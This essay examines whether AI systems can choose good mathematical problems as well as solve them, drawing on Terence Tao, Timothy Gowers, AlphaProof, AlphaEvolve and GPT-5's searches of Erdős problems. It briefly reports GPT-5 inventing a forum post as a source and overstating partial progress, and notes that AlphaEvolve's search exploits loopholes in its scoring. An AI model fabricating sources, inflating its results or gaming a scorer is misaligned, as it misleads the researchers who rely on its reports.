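# Can AI pose good mathematical problems or only solve them? What mathematicians say

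## Posing and solving problems, and Terence Tao's view of AI as a co-pilot

Until recently, mathematicians both posed and solved open problems, which are questions nobody knows the answer to. During 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems solved many open problems, including some famous ones. But people had posed most of them, and mathematicians disagree about whether AI can also find problems worth working on.

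Posing a problem means choosing and formulating a question or conjecture to work on. A conjecture is a precise statement that someone proposes as true but has not proved. Solving a problem means proving or disproving a statement that someone has already formulated. Bernhard Riemann posed a problem in 1859 when he conjectured that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. His conjecture, now called the Riemann hypothesis, is still unproved after 167 years.

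It is easy to pose a mathematical problem if it doesn't have to be a good one. Terence Tao (2026), a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out in a thread on the social network Mathstodon on 8 September that anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, the digit whose position is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Nobody knows it, so the problem is open, but the answer would be a single digit and would teach nothing. Most possible problems, he wrote, are like this: they show no sign of leading to further insight, or they are so easy or so hopeless for known techniques that nobody learns from trying. He compared the situation to a country running short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean.

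A good problem is one that is likely to yield insight, methods or connections beyond its answer. Fermat's Last Theorem was one. In a June 2024 interview, Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Tao pointed out that the theorem began as a simple conjecture about natural numbers, but much of the mathematics developed to prove it is no longer about natural numbers.

Taste is the ability to tell, before doing the work, which problems and ideas are worth pursuing. A mathematician uses it to choose a problem and then, repeatedly, to choose how to approach it. These two kinds of choice are easy to confuse, and most of what Tao wrote and said about AI before 2026 concerns how to approach a problem.

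By December 2026, AI had become very good at solving problems. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, and published a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In early October, the rival company OpenAI had released hundreds of results at once. Gambhir (2026), a physicist, puts the number at about 700 in *Why are we even doing all this?*, a satire on the event.

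### An assistant that needs directing, 2023 to 2025

Tao has publicly tested AI tools for several years, and his opinion of them has changed as the tools have. In June 2023 the newest was GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, an essay for an anthology on AI, Tao described giving it the first few pages of a recent mathematical preprint. It returned half a dozen intelligent questions that an expert might ask after a talk on the paper. This is the essay's closest example to AI posing problems, but it is not very close, because the questions were about a finished piece of work and Tao wanted them to help him prepare his own talks and start to understand difficult papers.

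Tao trusted GPT-4's proofs much less. They read like an expert's but were often nonsense. Mathematicians learn to "smell out" a hopelessly wrong argument from its style, he wrote, but style was little help with text from an LLM, which had to be read line by line. Still, the nonsense often mentioned relevant concepts, and with effort an expert could sometimes repair it into a correct and original argument.

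In the essay, Tao also predicted that 2026-level AI, combined with proof checkers, internet search and symbolic algebra software, "when used properly, will be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research". This was a good prediction as far as correctness goes, and for the reason he gave: a reader can trust a proof in Lean without trusting the person or AI that wrote it. But a co-author usually also helps decide what the paper is about. Although Tao wrote that AI could already take an active part in a mathematician's decisions, he gave no example in which it had suggested a research problem.

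The co-pilot metaphor came a year later, in an interview that Christoph Drösser conducted with Tao for the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* and that Scientific American reprinted. Drösser asked him about a forecast by Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy, two co-founders of the AI company xAI, that machines would be better than any human at finding proofs within two to three years. Tao thought this "a little bit aggressive". For the same period, he imagined a mathematician in the middle of a proof who believes that some step is true, cannot see why, and asks the AI to fill it in. On a larger scale, he imagined people directing AI systems to prove hundreds or thousands of theorems at a time, rather than proving them one by one as they do now, like craftsmen painting wooden dolls. "We will still be driving, at least for now," he said, and added that in 50 years things might be different.

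In that interview, the driving consisted mainly of breaking an unsolved conjecture into smaller pieces, each more likely to be proved. This is hard because it is much easier to turn a problem into a harder one than into a simpler one, and Tao said that AI had shown no ability to do it better than people. He was also asked whether a system that knows every field might notice links between distant ones. This is closer to posing problems, since a conjecture often starts with a suspicion that two fields are connected. Tao found this use exciting but called the success rate "very lousy", since one suggestion in ten might be interesting and the other nine rubbish.

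Tao attributed this to a shortage of the right data. Published papers record what worked. Mathematicians pass on most of their intuition in conversation, in lectures and when advising students, and the most valuable records, in which someone tries an approach, sees it fail and knows how to fix it, are hardly ever published. If Tao was right, the literature would give an LLM many theorems to train on but little of the taste that produced them. That is a reason to expect LLMs to be weak at choosing problems, though Tao described the shortage as a general obstacle to training a mathematical AI and did not apply it to posing problems in particular.

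Two and a half years after the interview, Wu and Szegedy seem closer to right about proofs than Tao, because a system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis does more than fill in a missing step. Tao's view that the human directs the work has held up better. Even in the work on the Riemann hypothesis, according to Pagel, the human mathematician framed the question and guided the research.

Tao did mention posing at least once that year. According to OpenAI's summary of a panel discussion it hosted, he suggested that AI could help to create new conjectures and connect different fields without replacing human ingenuity. This was a hope for future tools, and he was less enthusiastic about a current one. According to Nicholson's *Terence Tao* (2026), he tried a new OpenAI model on difficult problems in September 2024 and compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely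 incompetent, graduate student". The comparison fits the division of labour in the interview, since a supervisor normally suggests the problem to a student at that stage and then watches for wrong turns. Tao also described a more equal relationship that autumn, in a conversation with *The Atlantic* that The Decoder summarised in *Renowned mathematician Terence Tao envisions AI-powered "industrial-scale mathematics"*. He pictured researchers talking with chatbots to develop and refine their own ideas.

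In June 2025, Tao returned to the idea of smell in a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman and gave the word a broader meaning. Programmers speak of code smell when a program looks wrong before anyone has found the bug. Tao said that mathematicians have a comparable sense that an approach is going wrong, and that it was not clear how to give AI systems this sense. He thought that chess and Go programs had acquired something like it, because they can rate a position as promising without being able to explain why. An AI system with a similar sense for proofs could judge whether splitting a problem in two had made it easier, an ability he had found missing a year earlier. Smell, as he used the term, helps mathematicians decide when to abandon an approach, but not which questions to ask.

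Later that year Tao helped test a different kind of tool, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses an LLM to write and rewrite short computer programs. Each program produces a mathematical object, which a second program scores. Over many rounds, the system keeps the highest-scoring programs and has the LLM vary them. In November 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported its results on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Many involved finding an extreme case, such as the arrangement of points that maximizes some quantity. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems and improved on it in several. In some cases it also turned a pattern found for a few sizes into a formula for all sizes.

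The people in this experiment chose the problems, decided what was worth maximising, and wrote the scoring programs. They had to write the programs carefully because the search would exploit a loophole in the scoring as readily as it would find a real improvement. The paper is therefore strong evidence about the search for examples and constructions, but it provides almost none about posing problems. It bears a little on the choice of problems, because a tool that can run through dozens of them shows with fairly little effort which old records are easy to beat, though a person still has to decide whether beating them matters.

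### Good problems as the scarce resource, 2026

By the spring of 2026, Tao had become considerably more positive about AI tools. Nicholson reports that at a conference in March he called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. In the summer he stopped arguing about what AI could do and asked what mathematicians wanted from it. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) starts by assuming that AI will soon perform a reasonable share of research-level tasks.

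The essay mainly argues that solving problems has always been a stand-in for other goals. Mathematicians also want to develop theories, understand the world, train students and sustain a community. In the past these goals advanced together. A hard problem might require a new technique, and researchers would form a group around it, train students in it and eventually write a textbook. The number of solved problems was then a fair measure of progress on the other goals. Tao argues that AI breaks this link through Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A company can now produce solutions in bulk without advancing the other goals.

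He therefore replaces the single step from open problem to solution with five: someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, the community digests and accepts it, and the result enters the standard theory of the field. AI speeds up the early steps far more than the late ones, so proofs pile up in between, a condition he calls "proof indigestion". As a remedy, he suggests that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof. The five steps start from problems that are already open, and the essay does not discuss where those problems come from.

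Tao took up that question three weeks later, in the thread with the digit of pi. He wrote that good open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion" and may become scarce. His argument starts from the purpose of a problem, which is what mathematicians expect to learn from working on it. They learn most from problems that are somewhat beyond existing methods but still within reach. To find such problems, they need a sense of which questions in a field can be solved by a routine method, which have stayed unsolved for decades, and where the boundary between them lies.

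Tao says AI tools have flattened this landscape in many areas. When a model can solve a student exercise and a ten-year-old open question in the same afternoon, its success no longer shows where the interesting boundary lies. Tao is sure that some problems are beyond AI, since mathematical difficulty has no upper limit and some questions are provably undecidable. But nobody can draw a clear new boundary between those problems and the ones AI can solve, because the technology changes too fast and the companies disclose neither their failures nor how they reached their successes.

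That leaves the identification of a promising problem as "the scarce and precious resource". Tao argued that this resource is also easy to lose, because even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort that solves it before the original project has produced all it might have. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising directions to themselves, which he warned would reverse centuries of open science.

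The remark about rumours was probably about a particular case. In *Two dire warnings*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI companies, takes it to refer to a dispute that week over the equations of fluid flow. Guillen (2026) describes the dispute in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*. Tristan Buckmaster announced that he and Alpöge had shown that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. He also accused OpenAI of misconduct. The next day OpenAI announced a corresponding result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, and credited an internal LLM. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, denied that any person or AI agent had looked at user data for the project.

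Whether or not the accusation is true, the case supports only part of Tao's worry. It makes it believable that news of other people's progress could set off a race. But whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down was already among the most famous questions in mathematics, and had been on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of million-dollar problems since 2000. Any leak would have revealed only that an old problem had become tractable. Tao's greatest fear is about new problems, whose value lies in someone having noticed them, and the dispute contains no example of that.

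On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists signed a declaration calling AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark harmful to mathematics. Tao published it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The signatories wrote that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

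The scarcity argument shows that good problems are scarce and that AI is using them up, but not that AI cannot find more. If AI could find them as fast as it solves them, the shortage would end, so Tao has to assume that it cannot, or at least not yet. None of the steps in the thread supports that assumption. The example of the digit of pi shows that nearly all blindly generated questions are worthless, but an LLM trained on the mathematical literature does not generate questions blindly, as the ones GPT-4 produced for Tao in 2023 already showed. Even his discouraging figure from 2024, one interesting connection in ten, would be quite useful to a mathematician with an hour to spare for sorting. With ten thousand suggestions, that rate would be useless unless the AI system could do the sorting, which requires taste.

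The loss of the difficulty landscape may also affect some people more than others. A company that runs a strong model on thousands of open problems and keeps the failures to itself has a fairly good map of what remains hard, which Tao says the rest of the field has lost. The company, or its model, could use that map to choose the next problem, and this would be compatible with Tao's argument.

The successes of 2026 do not settle whether AI can pose good problems. Pagel counted 13 famous problems with claimed AI-assisted solutions that year, compared with about three solved per year from 2015 to 2025 with no stated use of AI. This count measures only solving, because a problem had to be open and well known already to be included. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) wrote that the AI systems he has worked with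 are "already producing beautiful new ideas" and do far more than carry out arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. This counts against any claim that AI merely recombines known steps. But a beautiful idea may occur in the proof of someone else's conjecture, and Sahai was not writing about the choice of problems.

Tao gives a better reason to doubt AI's taste in the slides for a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October. Tao (2026) writes in *Math 2.0*, the post introducing the slides, that recent events significantly changed the talk, which he had planned more than a year earlier as "Machine Assisted Proof". He argues in the slides that mathematicians agree about what counts as a correct proof, and that a computer can check one. Together with plentiful digital data, this made solving problems unusually well suited to machine learning. Mathematicians do not agree about which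 mathematics is interesting or fruitful, and he finds current AI inadequate at subjective tasks. He adds that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after enormous spending on computing.

Posing a good problem is surely a subjective task. No program can determine whether a new conjecture is worth ten years of work, so a developer cannot train a model to pose problems as directly as to prove theorems. Posing will therefore probably lag behind solving, though it is much harder to say for how long. Mathematicians' disagreements about which problems are fruitful have limits. For more than a century, hardly anyone doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was a good problem. The literature also contains a long record of which conjectures turned out to be fruitful, and a model could in principle learn from it.

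## AlphaProof, the olympiads and Timothy Gowers's judgments

An AI system can practise proving theorems without human help, because a computer can check its proofs. AlphaProof was an early success of this method. Google DeepMind explained how it works in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). One AI model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Another tried to prove or disprove each statement, searching through possible next steps as a chess program searches through possible moves. When it found a proof that Lean accepted, the training procedure adjusted it to take similar steps more often. This is called reinforcement learning. AlphaProof practised on millions of problems over several weeks, and what it learned from easy ones helped it with harder ones. DeepMind published the details in *Nature* in November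 2025.

AlphaProof's reward depends only on whether a proof is correct, so a proof of a dull statement gets the same reward as a proof of a deep one. Training of this kind teaches a model nothing about which problems are interesting. According to Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blog post on the system's solutions, the Lean version of a problem sometimes meant something different from the original, but this did no harm because DeepMind only needed a large supply of statements for the system to practise on.

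### Problems that a committee chose

In July 2024 DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, in which secondary school students try to solve six hard problems. AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two in combinatorics. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

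The systems worked under different conditions from the students. DeepMind's staff translated the problems into Lean by hand before the systems started. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won a gold medal at the olympiad as a student and later a Fields Medal, was one of the two people who marked the solutions. He said the program had come up with a non-obvious construction, which was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". DeepMind published the remark without saying which construction he meant, but the hardest problem AlphaProof solved, which only five students managed, certainly required a non-obvious construction.

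Chen's *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* gives the full statement, which concerns functions f that turn rational numbers into rational numbers and satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of inputs. The students had to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for such a function. The answer is two, and ruling out a smaller answer requires a function for which two values occur. One such function splits a number into the whole number below it and a remainder, then subtracts the remainder instead of adding it. It turns 2.3 (2 + 0.3) into 1.7 and −2.3 (−3 + 0.7) into −3.7. The sum is −2 for these and for every other r that is not a whole number, and 0 for whole numbers.

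The rest of AlphaProof's solution impressed people less. It showed that three values are impossible by working through a very long list of cases, without proving anything general about the function. Lemmata calls this approach "a complete grind".

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that new models had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, enough for an unofficial gold medal. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, gave her reservations in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. The models often generate many solutions and submit the one they rate highest, as if several students had worked separately and handed in only the best answer. She also thought the olympiad problems were too unlike research, where one question can take nine years. She quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London,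 who had arrived at Cambridge as a student with an olympiad gold medal and "was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

Buzzard's remark was true of his own case but turned out to be a poor guide to AI. A new student with a gold medal lacks a researcher's years of reading and sense of what people in the field want to know. LLMs have been trained on the literature, and within a year of Riehl's article they were solving research problems. Olympiad results can't settle whether LLMs also have a sense of what is worth knowing.

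An olympiad committee chooses the six problems in advance and knows that each has a solution a gifted teenager can find in an hour or two. A researcher has no such assurance, since an open problem may be hopeless, trivial or badly put. This assurance also helped AlphaProof. When an olympiad problem asked for a number, AlphaProof had an LLM guess about a hundred possible answers and then tried to prove or disprove each one. This works well when the answer is guaranteed to exist and is probably simple.

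People translated the problems into Lean, which was also part of formulating them. One of the combinatorics problems concerns a snail that has to cross a grid without meeting hidden monsters, and the DeepMind team needed more than a day just to state it in Lean. Lemmata reports Gowers's explanation that people find the idea of a strategy natural but have trouble formalizing it.

### Variations that AlphaProof wrote for itself

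AlphaProof did pose some problems, however. During the contest it generated its own variations of the olympiad problems, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs it found until it could solve the original. In *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, Rute (2024) reported examples that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli had given in a podcast. AlphaProof might try to prove a statement only for even numbers, only for rational numbers, or only for numbers below some limit. Kohli also said that earlier methods could not have solved the contest problems even with months of computing, which made Rute think that the variations were the main advance.

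A made-up variation with a limit on one of the numbers shows how this can help. In another problem that AlphaProof solved, the students had to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n goes through 1, 2, 3 and so on. The only answer is a = b = 1, but it is hard to see why.

If b must be less than 2, then b = 1 and the two numbers become aⁿ + 1 and a + 1. When a = 2, their greatest common divisor alternates between 3 and 1 as n increases, so it never settles. In general, when n is odd, a + 1 divides aⁿ + 1, so the greatest common divisor is a + 1. When n is even, aⁿ + 1 leaves the same remainder as 2 when divided by a + 1, so the greatest common divisor is at most 2. It can therefore settle only if a + 1 is at most 2, which means that a = 1.

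This proof takes a few lines and depends entirely on the number a + 1. The key to the original problem is the number ab + 1, which equals a + 1 when b = 1. AlphaProof's solution shows that if ab + 1 divides the value at which the sequence settles, then a and b must both be 1, and then shows that ab + 1 does divide that value. A solver who has practised on the easy version is more likely to try ab + 1 on the hard one.

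The easy version has no value as a problem for mathematicians, because it takes five minutes and leads to no further mathematics. It would be useful to AlphaProof only if training on its proof made the system more likely to prove the original, which came from the committee. Training on its own variations changed the model only for the problem it was working on, so AlphaProof had no further use for them once it had solved that problem.

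One could object that human mathematicians pose problems like this all the time. They try special cases when they are stuck, and examiners often make small changes to old questions. For this reason, Teodoro Calonge, a computer scientist at the University of Valladolid, thought AlphaProof would force examiners to be more imaginative. He was commenting on the *Nature* paper in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad*. A variation can even meet the definition of a good problem on a small scale, because it can yield a method that is useful beyond its own answer.

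But AlphaProof could benefit from its variations without having taste, because it had a fixed target. It could generate many variations, prove those it could, and then check against the target whether they had helped. A mathematician choosing a research problem usually has no such target and has to judge the question before anyone knows where it leads.

### Gowers on the discoveries of 2026

Some time after the 2024 olympiad, the research group Epoch AI interviewed Gowers and three other mathematicians about the future of their field. Gowers imagined the computer as a test tube into which "you sort of stick the problem" before shaking it to see what comes out. A person still supplies the problem in this picture, but he thought AI would eventually do everything a human mathematician does, which would "take the human out of the loop". Evan Chen, the olympiad expert who wrote the solution notes,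 thought LLMs would be especially good at generating conjectures because they have read about every field, whereas people rely on chance conversations at conferences.

Gowers's opinion of current models rose sharply in the spring of 2026. On 8 May, he wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) that the model had produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him. He compared the result to "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026), a post on the philosopher's blog Logic Matters, highlighted this comparison.

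Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of dots can be exactly one centimetre apart if you draw n dots on a large sheet of paper. If the dots form a square grid with a spacing of one centimetre, there are about 2n such pairs, because nearly every dot has one neighbour to its right and one above it. In a finer grid, with a spacing of a fifth of a centimetre, two dots are also one centimetre apart if they are three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Most dots then have 12 partners, which makes about 6n pairs. Still finer grids can give each dot more partners, but the number of partners grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

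Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does essentially better than such grids. According to OpenAI, its model found an infinite family of arrangements that beats them by a fixed power of n, so the advantage grows with the number of dots. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version of the argument they had checked themselves. They traced its crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh and by Golod and Shafarevich.

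Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote that paper, called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics". Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) also quotes his co-author Daniel Litt, who said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

The result is excellent, but a person had posed the problem 80 years earlier. People already knew it was a good problem, so the model didn't have to recognise that. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős problems, recalls in Marginal Revolution's *The AIs are “One of Us”* (2026) that Erdős returned to it many times. The Decoder reported that Erdős had offered $500 for a disproof.

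The model's success did depend on pursuing a direction that people had neglected. According to Scientific American, experts mostly agreed with Erdős and had spent more effort trying to prove the conjecture than trying to disprove it. Choosing which side of a question to work on usually takes taste, because a person may lose years on the wrong one, but a model can try both. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, described an advantage closer to stamina than to taste. He thought that AI systems have an edge because they can work for longer "in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed.

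In August OpenAI announced that it had solved ten more major problems. Gowers then examined this kind of success more closely in a blog post published on 12 August, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He found the new results "extraordinarily impressive" but noticed that nearly all the most famous problems LLMs had solved involved counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object that shows a general claim to be false, whereas a proof of the claim has to cover every case.

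Much of the post explains why the distinction is less clear than it looks. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, this means that there exists a number N beyond which the rule always holds. But nobody would call N an example that Vinogradov found, because all the difficulty lies in finding the primes. What people expected also matters. One of OpenAI's August results concerns a set of points in which a line joins every pair and each line has one of k colours. With enough points, some triangle must have all three sides in the same colour. The model showed that the number of points needed to force this grows faster than exponentially with k. Mathematicians who had expected exponential growth saw a counterexample. Gowers had once worked on an equivalent problem and had looked in what turned out to be the right direction, so he saw an example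 of something he had weakly expected.

Gowers concluded that LLMs probably have no special ability to find counterexamples as such. They can draw on a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they do well on problems where the best method is to try many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. Some ways of finding an example suit this approach, such as testing standard objects or picking an object at random. Others, such as making a guess, working out why it fails and improving it, require a sense of whether one is making progress. Gowers calls this sense a "nose". A good nose lets a mathematician abandon most branches of a search that would be too large even for a computer.

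Gowers means much the same by a "nose" as Tao does by a "sense of smell", and both think LLMs lack it because there is too little of the right training data. Gowers adds that there is little pressure on a model to learn to shorten its searches when it can run long ones. He suggests that developers might change this by penalising a model in training for exploring too many dead ends.

When ChatGPT 5.6 Pro could not solve an open problem for Gowers, it often replied that it had reduced the problem to a narrower and more precise question. He writes in the post that this sounds promising "until it has happened five times without any obvious progress having been made". The model was generating its own questions, as AlphaProof had done with its variations, but they were poor ones. This is one user's impression of a model that OpenAI has since replaced, but Gowers is an unusually good judge of which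 questions are useful.

Gowers expected the post to become outdated quickly, and part of it has. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros, so the proof that Alpöge produced with Claude in November is not a counterexample in any sense. This does not show that LLMs now have a nose, for which Gowers had proposed a stricter test. He would be convinced by a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. That solution far surpassed all earlier bounds with a method he had never thought of trying, and it led to a flurry of work on what else the method could do.

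The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that some of the press treated him as a sceptic, but he did not claim that there is anything LLMs will never be able to do. He thought they were likely to acquire a nose, probably quite soon. If people did keep an advantage for a while in some problems "or other mathematical activities", he expected it to be in those where a searcher has to discard most of the possibilities early.

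He did not name those activities, but choosing research problems is plausibly one of them, because trying many questions and hoping to get lucky works only with a quick way to tell which are good.

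## The October 2025 claim that GPT-5 had solved Erdős problems

Erdős's unit distance conjecture was famous long before an AI model disproved it, but most of his other questions were not well known. Mathematicians had forgotten many of them until Thomas Bloom put them on erdosproblems.com.

Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who travelled constantly and posed problems in papers, letters and conversation. He often offered a prize for a solution, from $10 to several thousand dollars, depending on how important or difficult he thought the problem was.

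Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the problems in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. Some were ambiguous, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. This was part of posing them, since nobody can solve a problem until it has a definite meaning. He hoped that modern methods would clear up the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" that showed the limits of mathematicians' knowledge.

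Bloom marks each problem as "open" or "solved". Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University and Mark Sellke of OpenAI write in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) that "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. An "open" problem may therefore already have been solved. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on Problem 490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem. He eventually found a solution in a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

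### Ten solutions that already existed

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney came across Problem 339 while browsing the website. He had seen similar conjectures before, and this one looked too approachable to still be open (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*).

Problem 339 is about sets of whole numbers from which you can make every large enough number by adding at most some fixed number of members. The squares are such a set, because every positive whole number is the sum of at most four of them. If you must use exactly four different squares, you can still make 30, which is 1 + 4 + 9 + 16, but not 31, which needs a repeated square, as in 25 + 4 + 1 + 1. Once you count far enough, the numbers you can make this way always make up at least a fixed positive share of the whole numbers counted. The problem is whether the same is true of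 every such set, with the set's own fixed number in place of four.

Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page. At the first attempt, it found a paper that had already answered the question.

Erdős and Ronald Graham had raised the question in a 100-page paper full of other problems. Roughly 700 later works cite that paper, and one of them might contain the answer, but it would take a person a very long time to check them all. To use a search engine instead, a mathematician has to guess how the solution was worded. Searching for "Problem 339" was no use, because the number came from Bloom's website and was less than two years old. With GPT-5, Sawhney could enter the problem itself without guessing the wording.

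He contacted Sellke, and together they asked GPT-5 about each of the nearly 700 problems that the website listed as open. They told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite that label. It found published solutions to ten problems, including 339.

eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) gives the order in which OpenAI's staff announced these finds on the social network X. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, praised GPT-5 Pro's literature search and wrote that it had "solved" (the quotation marks are his) Problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then reported the ten problems, which he described as "listed as open", and significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into an announcement that GPT-5 had found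 solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

Weil's phrase was false, although Sellke's was accurate. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that he personally had not known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, mocked it with a pun. Weil deleted his post, and Bubeck apologised. The Decoder criticised Bubeck more harshly than it did his colleagues, because he had known what GPT-5 contributed and had still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

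In these replies, Bloom, Hassabis and LeCun objected to how people at OpenAI had hyped GPT-5, and none of them discussed whether the model could tell a good problem from a dull one. The Decoder also reported Tao's view that, for the time being, AI would help mathematicians most by speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, rather than by solving the hardest problems. eWeek's summary adds hypothesis generation to the tedious tasks. That is closer to posing problems, but the article gives no example.

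### What GPT-5 had done

GPT-5's literature search was better than the jokes suggested. The solution to Problem 1043 was in a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even the paper's reviewer for the main database of mathematical reviews had overlooked it. The comment relied mostly on an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it. The paper that solved Problem 515 proved a more general result in different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question.

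For a partial version of Problem 750, GPT-5 also had to supply a small argument. Erdős asked whether every group of dots in a network of dots and lines contains a set of nearly half its dots with no lines between them. The old paper had constructed a network in which nearly all the dots of any group can be split into two sets with no lines inside either. Without being asked, GPT-5 pointed out that the larger of these is the set Erdős wanted, an easy step but one that no search engine would have taken.

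Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely reported finding a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. But in another case in the same paper, two computer scientists asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory, and it invented a forum post in which one of them had asked the question and received an answer.

The prompts asked GPT-5 to find published solutions, so the ten it found are not evidence about whether it could have solved those problems itself. No one asked it to pose or choose a problem either. Sawhney chose the first one because he suspected, correctly, that it was too easy to have stayed unsolved, and he and Sellke then went through the whole list.

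They reported one result that came closer to what Weil had announced. They settled Problem 848 by combining a new idea from GPT-5 with earlier suggestions from three commenters on the website. Their work also led to the correction of a misprint in the statement of Problem 1041, which was the only thing in their account that changed the meaning of a problem.

### From old solutions to new ones

Bloom, Tao and others soon began posting unsuccessful literature searches on the website. If several LLMs search for a solution and find none, the literature probably doesn't contain one. Sawhney and Sellke call this a "soft certificate" that a problem is really open.

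People continued to mistake solved problems for open ones. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price, who had left college without a degree, started giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They noticed that it made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no LLM had previously solved an open Erdős problem fully autonomously. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

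This mistake was different from Weil's. In October, GPT-5 found other people's solutions and Weil presented them as new. In December, GPT-5.2 produced a proof, but the problem had already been solved.

By 4 January 2026, less than three months after Weil wrongly said that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve one, Problem 728, which is about divisibility. This time nobody could find an earlier solution. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, to check the proof.

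Howlett reported in February that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the website's "solved" column since October. The column had grown by 111 in the previous 20 months. Most of the help was still literature search, but in at least two cases an LLM had produced an original proof with little human input.

Google DeepMind went through the problems more systematically. According to Quanta Magazine, a team of 24 researchers used its Gemini model to evaluate 700 conjectures that Bloom listed as open. In January they reported new solutions to four problems and forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team said its most capable agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. It had tried only problems that someone had already translated into Lean.

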